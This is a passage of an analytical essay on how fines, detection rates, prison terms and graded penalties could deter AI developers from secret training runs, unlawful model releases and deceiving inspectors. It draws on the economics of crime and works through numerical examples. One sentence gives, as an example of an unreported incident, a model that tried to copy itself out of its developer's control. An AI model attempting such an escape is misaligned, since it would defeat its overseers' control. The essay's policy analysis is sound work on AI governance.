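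Suppose there are ten developers, each worth $10 billion. Each could gain anything from zero to $2 billion by breaking a rule, with every amount equally likely. The state spends $25 billion × p² on detection, so catching a tenth of violators costs $250 million and catching a fifth costs $1 billion. With h in billions of dollars, the condition becomes:

50 × (h − 10p) = 50p, so p = h/11

If the expected harm of a violation is $2 billion, the detection rate p should be about 0.18, and the developers with the most to gain will still break the rule. If the expected harm is $2.2 billion, p should be 0.2, which deters everyone. Raising p further would prevent no more violations, so p should also be 0.2 when the expected harm is $82 billion, or $246 billion with a future generation included. Much of the disagreement about how to value extinction therefore does not affect the optimal detection rate.

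The size of V matters when full deterrence is expensive. If each developer could gain $9.9 billion, p would have to exceed 0.99. Finding almost every hidden violation might cost a great deal, and only a very large V would justify the expense.

The poorest developers may need the highest probability of detection, p, because the state must keep p above g/W, the developer's gain from a violation divided by its wealth. A company worth $1.75 trillion with $100 billion to gain obeys if p is 0.06. A start-up worth $1 billion with $500 million to gain obeys only if p is above 0.5.

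Differences in wealth can also make the maximal fine too severe for the rich. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) finds that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest offenders, and may be below the wealth of most. Their earlier article explains that taking everything a rich person owns may deter acts whose benefits exceed their harm. This concern is much weaker for violations that risk extinction, because society would want to deter them all.

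### When no fine is large enough

If the gain exceeds the offender's wealth, W, the offender has more to win than to lose even when the state catches every violator. When the probability of getting caught, p, is low, a much smaller gain can make the violation worthwhile, because the expected fine is at most pW. In Shavell's example, a person with $5,000 and a 1 percent chance of getting caught will break the law for a gain of $100, since the expected fine cannot exceed $50.

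AI developers may expect gains of this size. Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion believes that secretly training a more powerful model would give it a 10 percent chance of winning business worth $30 trillion. The expected gain is $3 trillion, so even the certain loss of everything it now owns would not deter the company.

The state might be able to seize the gain as well. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, includes the gain in the largest fine an offender can pay. Deterrence then requires p(W + g) > g. In this example, p would have to exceed 0.63, which is difficult but possible. This assumes the state can still collect after the company has succeeded. A developer that expects superintelligent AI to put it beyond the reach of any government would ignore the threat.

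A developer may also believe its model carries no risk. This belief undermines a harm-based sanction, since the developer expects never to pay it. An act-based sanction still works, because the developer only has to believe that inspectors might catch the violation.

Developers who take the risk seriously have some reason to be careful even without a fine, because they would die too. But at $10 million a life, the deaths of all 5,000 employees at a company would make up only $50 billion of the $82 quadrillion in harm, which is less than a millionth.

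Deterrence also depends on how likely developers think detection is. Shavell notes that people often misjudge small probabilities, sometimes exaggerating them and sometimes ignoring them. A state that relies on a 1 percent chance of an enormous fine therefore risks failing to deter developers who treat that chance as zero.

Where sanctions cannot work, Shavell recommends preventing the act. If police would rarely catch someone polluting a reservoir, the town should fence it off. A court order may be the best way to control a firm that could do great harm and has few assets. For AI, the equivalent might be refusing a company permission to operate a large training facility, as governments can do with nuclear plants. Unlike a fine, such a barrier, if effective, stops the company however much it hopes to gain.

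Prevention can be expensive, though. Shavell notes that putting a police officer in every car would stop bad driving, but at an absurd cost. He also warns that a state with little information may prevent harmless activity. But as V rises, a larger prevention budget becomes worthwhile, even though a larger fine would achieve nothing.

### Prison and dissolution

Prison lets the state threaten people with more than the loss of their money. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, offenders compare their gain with the expected value of the fine and the prison term together. Suppose a researcher owns $2 million and would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison. If p is 0.1, taking all the researcher's money gives an expected penalty of $200,000. Adding a ten-year sentence raises it to $1.2 million.

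In the model, the state should fine an offender up to the limit of their wealth before adding any prison time. If someone in prison still has money, the state can shorten the sentence slightly and raise the fine to match. Deterrence stays the same, and society saves part of the cost of imprisonment. Friedman points out in *The Case Against Efficient Punishment* that a $1,000 fine costs the criminal $1,000 and brings in $1,000 for the legal system, so the net cost is zero. With prison, the criminal's loss benefits nobody, and taxpayers also pay to run the prison.

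A threat of prison that deters everyone costs almost nothing, because nobody goes to prison. Shavell argues that a state with perfect information should not imprison people whom no sentence could deter, because punishing them would add expense without deterring anyone. That argument considers only deterrence. Imprisoning a determined developer may stop that person from trying again, and the benefit could far exceed the cost of imprisonment.

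Longer prison sentences may not compensate for poor detection as well as larger fines do. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that the first years in prison may be the worst, because of brutal treatment and the stigma of a conviction. People also tend to care less about years in the distant future. Doubling a sentence would then less than double its deterrent effect, so a shorter sentence with a higher chance of detection may be better. If each extra year were worse than the one before, the longest sentence would be best.

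Offenders can also hide their wealth. Friehe and Tabbach (2021) find in a draft paper that when the state can observe an offender's wealth, it should generally take all of that wealth and add either the maximum prison term or none. The total penalty then often rises with wealth. If the state cannot observe wealth, the total penalty must not rise with it, because rich offenders would pretend to be poor.

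A company cannot go to prison, but a court can dissolve it. For shareholders, dissolution is no worse than a fine equal to the company's full value, so it does not increase the maximum deterrent. It is also more wasteful, because closing a company may destroy useful products, whereas a fine transfers money to the state. Its main advantage is that it stops the dangerous work, at least until the staff regroup elsewhere.

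### Risk aversion

The calculations so far mostly assume that offenders care only about the expected penalty. Most people are risk averse, so doubling a loss makes it more than twice as bad for them. Shavell compares a 20 percent chance of a $1,000 fine with a 40 percent chance of a $500 fine. The expected penalty is $200 in both cases, but the larger fine deters a risk-averse person more.

Risk aversion can make the best fine much smaller than the maximum, as *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979) was the first to show. The argument depends on the people who break the law anyway and have to live with the risk of ruin. It holds even though risk aversion could also let the state cut detection further under the largest possible fine, which Becker favored.

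Suppose someone has $2 million, and their well-being is the logarithm of their wealth. A $1 million fine would lower their well-being by ln 2, or about 0.693. If the detection probability is 0.1, the expected loss of well-being is 0.0693. A $1.9 million fine would leave them only $100,000 and lower their well-being by ln 20, or about 3. With this larger fine, the state can reduce the detection probability to about 0.023 and keep the expected loss at 0.0693.

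Leaving aside what the person gains from the violation, each threat is as bad as a certain loss of about $134,000. But the state collects an average of $100,000 from each violator under the smaller fine and only about $44,000 under the larger one. The remaining $90,000 of the violator's loss under the larger fine is the burden of bearing risk, which nobody receives. The larger fine is therefore better only if the state saves more on detection than the roughly $56,000 in revenue it loses per violation.

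The numbers depend heavily on the formula for well-being. If well-being is the logarithm of wealth, losing everything is infinitely bad, so any chance of it would deter anyone. Real people accept small risks of ruin, so a state should not take this result literally.

Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies most directly to acts that some people ought to commit because their gain exceeds the harm. Kaplow considers the case where no one's gain exceeds the harm. In his example, each violation does 1 unit of harm. Nine-tenths of people would gain 0.1 from a violation, the rest would gain 1, and everyone starts with a wealth of 12.

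When detection costs very little and people are risk neutral, the state should deter only those with little to gain from a violation. A fine equal to the offender's entire wealth and a detection probability of 0.0083 are enough to do this. Deterring the others isn't worth the cost of more detection, because their gain equals the harm. If people are risk averse, the state should keep the same fine and raise the detection probability to 0.0394, which deters everyone. The extra detection is worthwhile because nobody then bears the risk of being fined.

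Kaplow then makes detection far more expensive. Deterring everyone would cost almost as much as all the harm it prevented, so the state should again deter only those with little to gain from the act. The best fine is 9.84, less than the roughly 11.9 that offenders could pay, and the best detection probability is about 0.006. The lower fine reduces the risk borne by the tenth of the population who still commit the act.

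Extinction is closer to Kaplow's case where detection is cheap, because the harm is so large compared with the likely cost of inspections. If the state can deter every developer, it should use the maximal fine, even if developers are risk-averse, because nobody will break the law and have to pay the fine. Risk aversion would be a reason to lower the fine if some violations were impossible to deter, or if developers who obey the law feared a mistaken conviction.

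### Researchers and companies

Risk aversion probably has the most effect on salaried researchers. Someone with $2 million in savings cannot spread the risk of losing it. In the example above, they would not risk either fine for a $100,000 bonus, although for a risk-neutral person the risk of the smaller fine would only just cancel out the bonus. But a researcher who received $10 million for joining a forbidden project would still be better off after paying a $1.9 million fine.

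Shareholders, by contrast, often own many companies, so the failure of one may cost them only a small part of their wealth. Limited liability also means that they can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. The expected value of a very large fine can therefore overstate what they expect to lose. Suppose a company worth $1 billion faces a $5 billion fine for a violation that has a 10% chance of being detected. The expected fine is $500 million, but the owners can lose only $1 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million. They would still profit on average from a violation that earned them $200 million.

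Raising the fine further while cutting detection weakens deterrence. With a $50 billion fine and a detection probability of 0.01, the expected penalty on paper is still $500 million, but the owners' expected loss falls to $10 million. Becker's approach of cutting detection and raising fines saves money only while offenders can pay the higher fines.

A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose. If it is worth only $20 million and the state catches half of all violators, its owners' expected loss is at most $10 million, however large the fine. They may choose a dangerous project that could rescue the company over a safe one that would let it fail slowly.

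Penalties on executives and researchers can therefore add deterrence when fines on the company no longer do. Shavell notes that aversion to risk usually falls as wealth rises, so wealthy founders may be harder to influence than their employees. An employer can also weaken a personal fine by promising to reimburse it, so the state would have to ban such promises or rely on prison.

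## Graded penalties for graded violations

If every violation carries the maximum fine, the fines give a developer that has already filed a report late no reason to avoid a worse violation. Marginal deterrence means punishing worse violations more, so that companies willing to break the law still have a reason to choose a less dangerous way of doing it.

Bentham and Cesare Beccaria both wrote about the idea in the eighteenth century. George Stigler gave it its modern name in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, a 1970 article on Becker's theory that was later reprinted in a collection (Stigler, 1974). Becker's theory limits punishment partly by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler doubted that society places any value on the offender's gain from murder, rape or arson, so he needed another reason for punishments to stop short of the maximum.

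Stigler argued that penalties should be graded because offenders choose between crimes. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker has no reason to stop at assault. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. As Stigler put it, "marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence". He concluded that the expected penalty should rise with the offender's gain, so that a larger offence never leaves anyone better off than a smaller one. The state can raise the expected penalty by punishing serious offences more heavily or by pursuing serious offenders more tenaciously.

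Stigler also noticed that repeated small offences are riskier for the offender than a single large one. Someone who commits n offences, each with a detection probability of p, gets caught at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.2, five offences carry a 67 percent chance of getting caught. Under a flat penalty, a developer would therefore rather do one large illegal training run than five smaller ones with the same total gain.

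### A developer with two violations to choose from

Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by training a model above a legal limit, and $1.2 billion in total if it also deceived the inspectors. The detection probability is 0.2 in both cases. The table shows the developer's expected gain minus the expected penalty under three sets of fines.

| Fines | Training only | Training and deceiving inspectors | The developer's choice |
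|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion for either | $200 million | $400 million | Both violations |
| $2 billion for training, $4 billion for the two together | $600 million | $400 million | Training only |
| $7 billion for either | −$400 million | −$200 million | Neither |

Under the flat $4 billion fine, deceiving the inspectors adds $200 million to the developer's gain and nothing to the expected penalty. Halving the fine for training without deception makes honesty more profitable than deception, but the developer still trains the model. The flat $7 billion fine is better than either because it leads the developer to obey the law completely.

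Any flat fine above $6 billion would do the same, so a state that can collect that much from every developer does not need to grade its penalties in this example. Grading matters when no available penalty would stop some developers, because they own too little or have too much to gain.

The $2 billion fine for training alone could also be higher. Deception adds $200 million to the gain, so the fine for both violations has to exceed the fine for training by more than $200 million divided by 0.2, or $1 billion. If the fine for both violations is $4 billion, the state can set the fine for training alone at up to just under $3 billion.

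### How grading weakens deterrence

A lower fine for the lesser violation may tempt developers who would otherwise have obeyed the law. Suppose a second developer would gain $500 million from training above the limit, or $600 million if it also deceived the inspectors. The flat $4 billion fine carries an expected penalty of $800 million, which deters it. If the fine for training falls to $2 billion, the expected penalty falls to $400 million, so this developer trains the model too.

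Setting the fine at $2.9 billion solves the problem for both developers, because the second obeys and the first still prefers training alone. But a third developer that would gain $700 million from training and $750 million from both violations would obey under the flat fine and break the law under the graded one. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid when developers differ and the state cannot tell them apart.

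When harms are moderate, the loss can be worth accepting. Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1989; journal version 1992) shows that penalties may need to rise more steeply with harm when people can choose between offences than when each person has only one offence available.

Suppose factory owners each have $1 million and face a 50 percent chance of detection. A small leak does $100,000 of damage and a large spill does $1 million. If the fine equals the harm divided by the probability of detection (h/p), it is $200,000 for the leak and $2 million for the spill. But an owner can pay only $1 million, so the expected penalty for a spill is $500,000, half the harm.

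Now suppose the state cuts the fine for a leak to $180,000, which lowers the expected penalty from $100,000 to $90,000. This tempts owners who would gain between $90,000 and $100,000 from a leak. Each of their leaks is a net loss to society of at most $10,000. The lower fine also persuades some owners to cause a leak instead of a spill. Each of them gives up a little over $400,000 in gains but does $900,000 less damage, so society is almost $500,000 better off for each switch. The lower fine is an improvement unless the newly tempted owners greatly outnumber those who switch.

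### A whole range of violations

In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994), people choose how far to take a harmful activity, such as how many gallons of waste to pour into a lake. Inspectors monitor every level of the activity at the same rate, but the state can prosecute and punish some levels more than others. The state chooses the marginal expected penalty, which is how much the expected penalty rises when someone goes slightly further.

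Mookherjee and Png find that for minor acts the expected penalty should rise by less than the extra harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. If each gallon does $100 of damage, for example, each extra gallon in a minor violation should add less than $100 to the expected penalty. Lenient treatment of small offences gives people a reason not to commit larger ones.

For more harmful acts, the penalty may need to rise by more or less than the extra harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. This is probably because the two costs have opposite effects. Expensive monitoring leads the state to tolerate some violations, as in Becker's theory. But if prosecution is expensive, each violation costs society more, which is a reason to raise the penalty, just as the state's cost of imposing a fine, k, raises the fine in the basic rule.

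The drawback of this leniency, as Bond and Hagerty (2009) point out in *Preventing crime waves*, is that under the best schedule in this model, some people typically commit minor offences that the state could have deterred cheaply.

Proposals for regulating AI often include a legal range of this sort. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes regulating training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, and developers below it would not face the same burden. Some smaller models may carry a little risk, but not regulating them gives developers a reason to stay under the limit.

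### When even a small violation risks extinction

The rule h/p seems to leave no room for grading penalties when violations might contribute to human extinction. If a company is worth $4 billion, p is 0.2 and the harm counts everyone now alive, the standard fine exceeds everything the company owns once a violation adds a risk of extinction of about one in 100 million. Failing to report that a model had tried to copy itself out of the company's control might well add that much. Failing to report the attempt, training a model unlawfully and deceiving inspectors would then all carry the maximum fine.

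The reasoning in the factory example also doesn't apply to extinction. The fine for a leak started at h/p, so owners tempted by a slightly lower fine would gain almost as much as the harm they did. With extinction, even the maximal fine is far below h/p, so every developer tempted by a lower fine does far more harm than it gains.

But setting the fine for each violation separately ignores the fact that developers choose between them. Let r₁ be the risk of extinction that the lesser violation adds and r₂ the risk from the graver one. Since the developers' gains are tiny by comparison, lowering the fine for the lesser violation makes the world safer if:

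developers who step down × (r₂ − r₁) > developers newly tempted × r₁

The money value of extinction cancels out of this condition because it multiplies both sides equally. Two governments that agree about the risks and about how developers would respond should therefore make the same choice about grading, even if one counts a trillion future people and the other counts only its own citizens.

If the graver violation is ten times as risky as the lesser one, grading helps as long as it tempts fewer than nine developers into the lesser violation for each one that steps down to it. If the graver violation is only one and a half times as risky, grading helps only if more than two developers step down for each one it tempts. A missed report probably adds a small fraction of the risk of training a dangerous model in secret, so the argument for a much lower fine is strong. The argument for a lower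 fine for training a dangerous model without deceiving anyone is weaker, because the training itself may account for most of the risk, though it is stronger if inspectors who know about the model can shut it down in time.

In *Hanged for a Sheep*, Friedman and Sjostrom (1993) find that the possibility of a more serious crime tends to lower the best penalty for a less serious one, but can also raise it. With AI, the best penalty could be higher when the lesser violation makes the worse one possible. Nobody can release an illegal model without training it first, so a fine that prevents the training also prevents the release.

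### Aiming detection at the worst violations

In Shavell's model, grading helps because one general level of enforcement determines the chance of catching every kind of offender. For example, a police officer by the roadside may notice both speeding and littering. If the state can choose its enforcement effort separately for each offence, he finds that the best penalties are equal. The state can then set every fine at the maximum and deter the worse offence by detecting it more often.

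Wilde (1992), in *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, describes a puzzle that had troubled economists since Becker. Becker's case for rare detection and enormous penalties seems to apply equally to every crime that a threat can deter. The working-paper version, Wilde (1989), finds that more harmful crimes should carry heavier penalties only in special cases, and only if the state's efforts against different crimes share some of their costs.

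Detection can replace graded fines in the earlier example. Suppose the fine stays at a flat $4 billion, but inspectors catch 20 percent of developers that only train above the limit and 26 percent of those that also deceive them. The developer now expects to make $200 million from training alone and $160 million from training and deceiving, so it trains above the limit but does not deceive inspectors. Because the fine for training stays at $4 billion, cautious developers have no new reason to break the law. If the state could raise the two detection rates to 26 and 31 percent, the developer would obey the law.

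An AI regulator probably could not aim its detection this precisely. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four ways outsiders can alert the authorities under the European Union's AI Act: warnings from a scientific panel, reports from whistleblowers, complaints from citizens, and complaints from companies that build on another developer's model. Any of these might reveal a minor violation or a grave one. Monitoring large data centres is more specific because it mainly helps find large training runs. A regulator that relied on both outside reports and monitoring would have some control over which violations it found, but not as much as equal penalties require.

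Deception causes a further difficulty because it makes detection less likely. If it halves the detection probability to 0.1, the graded fines of $2 billion and $4 billion no longer deter it. The developer expects to make $600 million from training alone and $800 million if it also deceives the inspectors. If the larger fine stayed the same, the state would have to cut the fine for training to less than $1 billion to remove the incentive to deceive. Friedman and Sjostrom note more generally that fines need not rise in step with expected penalties when some offenders are harder to catch than others. A graver violation that is also better hidden needs a much larger fine than the less serious violation.

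Deterring a grave violation may not require a high chance of catching it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two countries to restrain AI development. In its example, inspectors have 12 months to catch a country that secretly pushes ahead. They can deter the country with an average of 0.032 findings a month, or a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as many findings. This higher rate matters more for governments or developers that no penalty can deter.

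### When many developers break the law at once

Regulators cannot hire and train inspectors quickly. In the model in *A Simple Model of Crime Waves, Riots, and Revolutions* (Tabarrok, 1997), when crime rises faster than enforcement, police have too many cases, courts and prisons fill up, and the state punishes a smaller share of offenders. Each person who commits a crime then makes crime less risky for everyone else.

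Bond and Hagerty show that graded penalties are more useful in these conditions. In their model, two people each choose between obeying the law, a moderate violation and a severe one. The authority has enough staff to investigate only one of them. It sees an imperfect signal of what each has done and investigates whoever looks worse. If both behave the same way, each has a 50 percent chance of being investigated.

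Suppose two AI developers can each gain $5.2 billion from a severe violation or $2.6 billion from a moderate one, and the maximum fine is $10 billion. If one developer obeys, the other has a 70 percent chance of being investigated for a severe violation and a 62 percent chance for a moderate one. If one commits a severe violation, the other has a 50 percent chance of being investigated if it does the same, and a 38 percent chance if it commits a moderate violation instead.

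With a flat $10 billion fine, two outcomes are stable. If both developers obey, neither wants to break the law, because a severe violation would have an expected penalty of $7 billion. If both commit severe violations, each expects to make $200 million after subtracting an expected penalty of $5 billion. Neither wants to switch to a moderate violation, because its expected penalty of $3.8 billion is larger than the gain.

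If the fine for a moderate violation is cut to $6 billion, a developer that switches from a severe to a moderate violation has an expected penalty of $2.28 billion and an expected net gain of $320 million, so it prefers to switch. Once both developers have switched, each again faces a 50 percent chance of investigation. The expected penalty of $3 billion then exceeds the $2.6 billion gain from a moderate violation, so the lower fine leads both developers to obey.

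If the developers had been obeying the law from the start, the same cut would have achieved nothing. A deeper cut to $4 billion would have done harm, because a developer that was the only one to break the law would face an expected penalty of $2.48 billion for a moderate violation, less than it would gain. Bond and Hagerty prove that in a crime wave, the first effect of lowering the moderate penalty is always to reduce crime. When crime is low, the first effect is often to increase it, particularly if the authority's signals are poor.

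They also find that hiring more investigators can sometimes make severe violations more common, because it can reduce the advantage of committing a moderate violation instead. Better information about whom to investigate does not have this effect when crime is low. If most developers already comply, a regulator may therefore gain more by protecting whistleblowers than by adding inspectors.

AI regulators may never face a crime wave of this kind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A government could investigate all of them. Bond and Hagerty acknowledge that a society that cared enough about preventing violations would give the authority enough staff to penalise every violator, in which case the number of violators would no longer affect each one's chance of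 escaping. A crime wave is more plausible if dangerous models become cheap enough for hundreds of companies to train.

### A ladder for AI violations

Failing to report an incident should rank lowest on any scale of AI violations. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that do not, although *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the state has created no new liability for the harm AI causes. Training without permission is more serious. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes letting only developers who submit to oversight train potentially risky frontier systems, partly to discourage secret training runs. Releasing an unlawful model is more dangerous still, because other people can then misuse it, and a developer that publishes the model's weights cannot take them back.

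Obstruction, such as lying to inspectors or destroying records, is hard to assign to one level because it does no direct damage but can conceal any of the other violations. It therefore makes sense to add the penalty for obstruction to the penalty for whatever the developer was hiding.

The company's wealth limits the total the state can fine it for these violations. To deter each further step, the additional fine must exceed the additional gain divided by the detection probability, p. The table applies this to a company worth $4 billion, using invented gains and p = 0.2 throughout.

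| Violation | Additional gain | Additional fine must exceed | Fine the state sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing an incident report | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| Training above the legal limit | $1 billion | $5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Releasing the model | $300 million | $1.5 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Deceiving inspectors | $200 million | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |

The fines add up to $3.96 billion, which the company can just afford. Deterring the training would take a fine larger than the company is worth, so the state uses most of what the company can pay to deter the other violations. The company trains the model, but it reports incidents, does not release the model and tells inspectors the truth.

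A government would accept this only if it could not prevent the training, especially if the training itself was the main danger. Raising p to 0.38 would be better, because fines totaling just under $4 billion would then deter all four violations. A flat $4 billion fine would also keep the company from starting. But if the company had trained the model anyway, perhaps because it underestimated the chance of detection, only the separate fines would give it a reason not to release the model or lie about it. Prison terms for executives could extend the scale.

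The state also has to decide how to treat repeat offenders. *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* finds that punishing both graver and repeated offences more heavily can make a penalty system inconsistent. If the $60 million fine for a missed report rose tenfold with each repetition, the third missed report would carry a nominal fine of $6 billion, five times the fine for unlawful training. A company that had already missed two reports would risk everything it owned by missing a third, so the fine for unlawful training would no longer deter it. Three-strikes laws for ordinary crime carry a similar risk.

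## Mistaken convictions and innocent developers

The fines described so far fall only on developers that break the law, but real courts sometimes clear violators (false acquittals) and punish developers that complied (false convictions). Both errors weaken deterrence, and false convictions also give lawful developers a reason to abandon safe work.

### How errors weaken deterrence

The economist Ivan Png worked out the effect in a 1986 article, and Polinsky and Shavell explain his result in their survey. Let p be the chance that a developer comes before a court, whether or not it has broken the law. Earlier sections included the chance of a guilty verdict in p, but here it is separate. The court clears a violator with probability a and convicts a compliant developer with probability c.

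A violator gains g and pays the fine f with probability (1 − a)p. A compliant developer gains nothing extra but still pays f with probability cp. Breaking the law is the better choice when:

g − (1 − a)pf > −cpf

which simplifies to:

g > (1 − a − c)pf

False acquittals reduce the expected penalty for breaking the law, and false convictions reduce the benefit of obeying it. Raising either error rate by one percentage point reduces deterrence by the same amount.

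Suppose a is 0.2, c is 0.1, p is 0.2 and the fine is $10 billion. If courts made no mistakes, the expected penalty for a violation would be $2 billion. With these error rates, a violator expects to pay $1.6 billion and a compliant developer expects to pay $200 million. Breaking the law therefore adds only $1.4 billion to a developer's expected fine, so deterrence is 30 percent weaker.

The state could restore the lost deterrence by raising the fine to about $14.3 billion or raising p to about 0.29. Either change would increase an innocent developer's expected fine to about $286 million. At these error rates, innocent developers always expect to pay one-seventh of the amount that deters violators. If a and c add to 1, the court convicts the innocent as often as the guilty, so no fine deters anyone.

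Png's condition assumes that compliant developers and violators are equally likely to end up in court. If only 5 percent of compliant developers did, their expected fine would fall to $50 million and deterrence would rise to $1.55 billion. Better information about whom to investigate therefore both protects innocent developers and strengthens deterrence.

In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, Lando (2006) argues that wrongful convictions do not lower deterrence when a court convicts one party for another's crime. Breaking the law does not remove that risk, so the risk gives nobody a reason to break it. In *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) reply that false convictions leave deterrence unharmed only in very limited circumstances. Courts can also misjudge the act itself, as in Garoupa and Rizzolli's example of a wise stock investment mistaken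 for insider trading.

Most disputes about AI would probably be about whether an act was a violation. Everyone would know which company trained a model, but not whether the model was too dangerous to train. Mistakes about who committed a violation are more likely when a model is stolen or released anonymously.

### Why courts may often be wrong about AI

Legal limits on a model's abilities tend to be vague. Suppose a law forbids companies to release a model that gives substantial help in building a biological weapon. Experts could disagree about whether a release breaks this law, because the amount of help depends on what the user already knows.

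Tests of a model's abilities are also noisy. Suppose a court treats a score of 50 or more on a 100-question test as proof of danger. A lawful model that can answer 45 percent of such questions has about an 18 percent chance of scoring 50 or more. A dangerous model that can answer 55 percent has about a 13 percent chance of scoring below 50. Together, these errors reduce deterrence by almost a third. With 1,000 questions, each error would have less than a one in a thousand chance of occurring, but a longer test does not help if the questions fail to measure the danger.

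A model's dangerous abilities may also surprise its developer. Users might discover them after release by phrasing requests in a new way or connecting the model to other software. A court judging in hindsight may wrongly conclude that the developer hid the danger or hardly looked for it.

Courts could more easily apply a limit on training computation, such as the 10^26 operations mentioned earlier, and would make fewer mistakes about who had broken it. But the limit would miss small dangerous models and restrict large harmless ones.

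### Abandoned projects and excessive precautions

An expected fine of $200 million works like a tax on a compliant developer. A company would abandon a safe project worth $150 million, and society would lose that profit and any benefit to customers. Economists call this chilling. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* gives the example of doctors who avoid high-risk patients because they fear mistaken malpractice verdicts.

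Developers that continue may take more precautions than the danger justifies. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, study firms that do not know exactly how much care a court will require. Such a firm has a reason to take less care, because it might escape liability even if it is careless, but also a reason to take more, because each extra precaution lowers its chance of being held liable.

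Suppose a developer has already taken every worthwhile precaution, and the remaining expected harm is $100 million. If a court would hold it liable half the time, the basic rule sets the fine at twice the harm, or $200 million. Suppose also that each further $1 million cut in harm lowers the chance of liability by one percentage point. Each cut then reduces the developer's expected fine by $1 million because the fine is smaller, and by another $2 million because the developer is less likely to pay it. The developer would therefore spend up to $3 million to prevent $1 million of harm. Calfee and Craswell's formula instead sets the fine at only two-thirds of the harm, or about $67 million.

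Excessive precaution is less of a concern when the harm is extinction, because even the maximum fine is usually far below the expected harm. Calfee and Craswell also show how to set a fine that does not vary with the harm. The fine should equal the harm that a little more care would prevent, divided by how much that extra care would lower the chance of punishment.

Suppose one more safety test would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, which is worth $82 million if we count the harm to everyone now alive. If the test also lowers the chance of conviction by one percentage point, the fine should be $8.2 billion, which a large company could pay. If the test would instead reduce the risk by one in a million, the fine should be $8.2 trillion. In either case, the developer may prefer precautions that impress a court to ones that make its models safer.

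According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), greater uncertainty about the law or the facts harms firms when larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement. As a result, a regulator has more reason to write clear rules if it aims its detection at the worst AI violations, as discussed in the previous section.

### Whether mistakes call for smaller penalties

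Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, finds that false convictions are not by themselves a reason for smaller fines. In the example above, suppose the state halves p to 0.1 and doubles the fine to $20 billion. It convicts half as many innocent developers, but each pays twice as much, so a compliant developer still expects to pay $200 million. Deterrence does not change either. Because fewer cases reach court, the state can also examine each one more carefully.

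This reasoning assumes that a mistake twice as large does twice as much harm, which is false if innocent people are risk averse. In *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence* (1980), Block and Sidak asked why the state should not deter price fixing with enormous penalties that it rarely imposes. They considered four objections and accepted only judicial error. A court might, for example, treat identical bids for a standard product as evidence of collusion. Polinsky and Shavell cite the article for the finding that, when people are risk averse, either kind of error generally lowers the best penalty.

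An earlier example showed that a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine deters someone with $2 million as well as a 2.3 percent chance of a $1.9 million fine. Suppose that innocent people face a tenth of these chances through false convictions. Under either threat, the risk is as bad for an innocent person as a certain loss of about $13,800. The state collects an average of $10,000 of this under the smaller fine and $4,400 under the larger one. The rest, the burden of bearing risk, rises from about $3,800 to $9,400 per person. Innocent people bear this burden even if the fine deters every violation.

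*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, the 2026 model of audits discussed earlier, reaches a similar conclusion, though it concerns people who game an automated classifier, such as loan applicants who lie about their assets, rather than AI developers. An audit catches a cheat with probability p and wrongly flags an honest applicant with a smaller probability, αp. D is the gain from cheating, and Δ is everything a cheat loses when caught, including the loan. The lender can deter cheating with any combination of detection and punishment for which pΔ = D.

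As mentioned earlier, a private lender chooses the largest Δ allowed and the least detection. A government would also count the harm to honest applicants. If each false accusation does harm of κΔ²/2, where κ is the weight on that harm, the best penalty for society is:

Δ* = √(2(qα + m) / (κqα))

Here q is the share of applicants who are honest and m is the cost of detection. The formula does not include D, the gain from cheating, so if D grows, the penalty should stay the same and detection should rise to D/Δ*.

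With values from one of the paper's simulations, Δ* is about 4.8 times the value of getting the loan. If the gain from cheating doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 of that value, the best detection rate rises from 8 to 17 percent. A private lender would set Δ at the maximum of 8, and its detection rate would be lower, rising from 5 to 10 percent. Once audits deter all cheating, further audits harm honest applicants and may eventually discourage them from applying.

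The argument for limiting penalties applies to AI if the harm from mistaken fines grows faster than the fines themselves, and it probably would. A mistaken $1 billion fine costs a $10 billion company a tenth of its value, while a mistaken $10 billion fine could close the company and break up its team of safety researchers. But the formula only compares policies that stop cheating completely. If a state detects too few violations for a moderate fine to deter them, a heavier fine may still be better than tolerating a risk of extinction.

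Compensation could reduce the harm of false convictions without weakening deterrence. In *Reducing False Guilty Pleas and Wrongful Convictions through Exoneree Compensation*, Mungan and Klick (2016) argue that large payments to people later cleared of a crime would also discourage innocent defendants from pleading guilty. In the running example, suppose the state later discovers half of its false convictions and fully compensates the developers in those cases. A compliant developer's expected loss falls from $200 million to $100 million, which raises deterrence from $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion. But a company may close before the compensation arrives.

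### The case for convicting on weaker evidence

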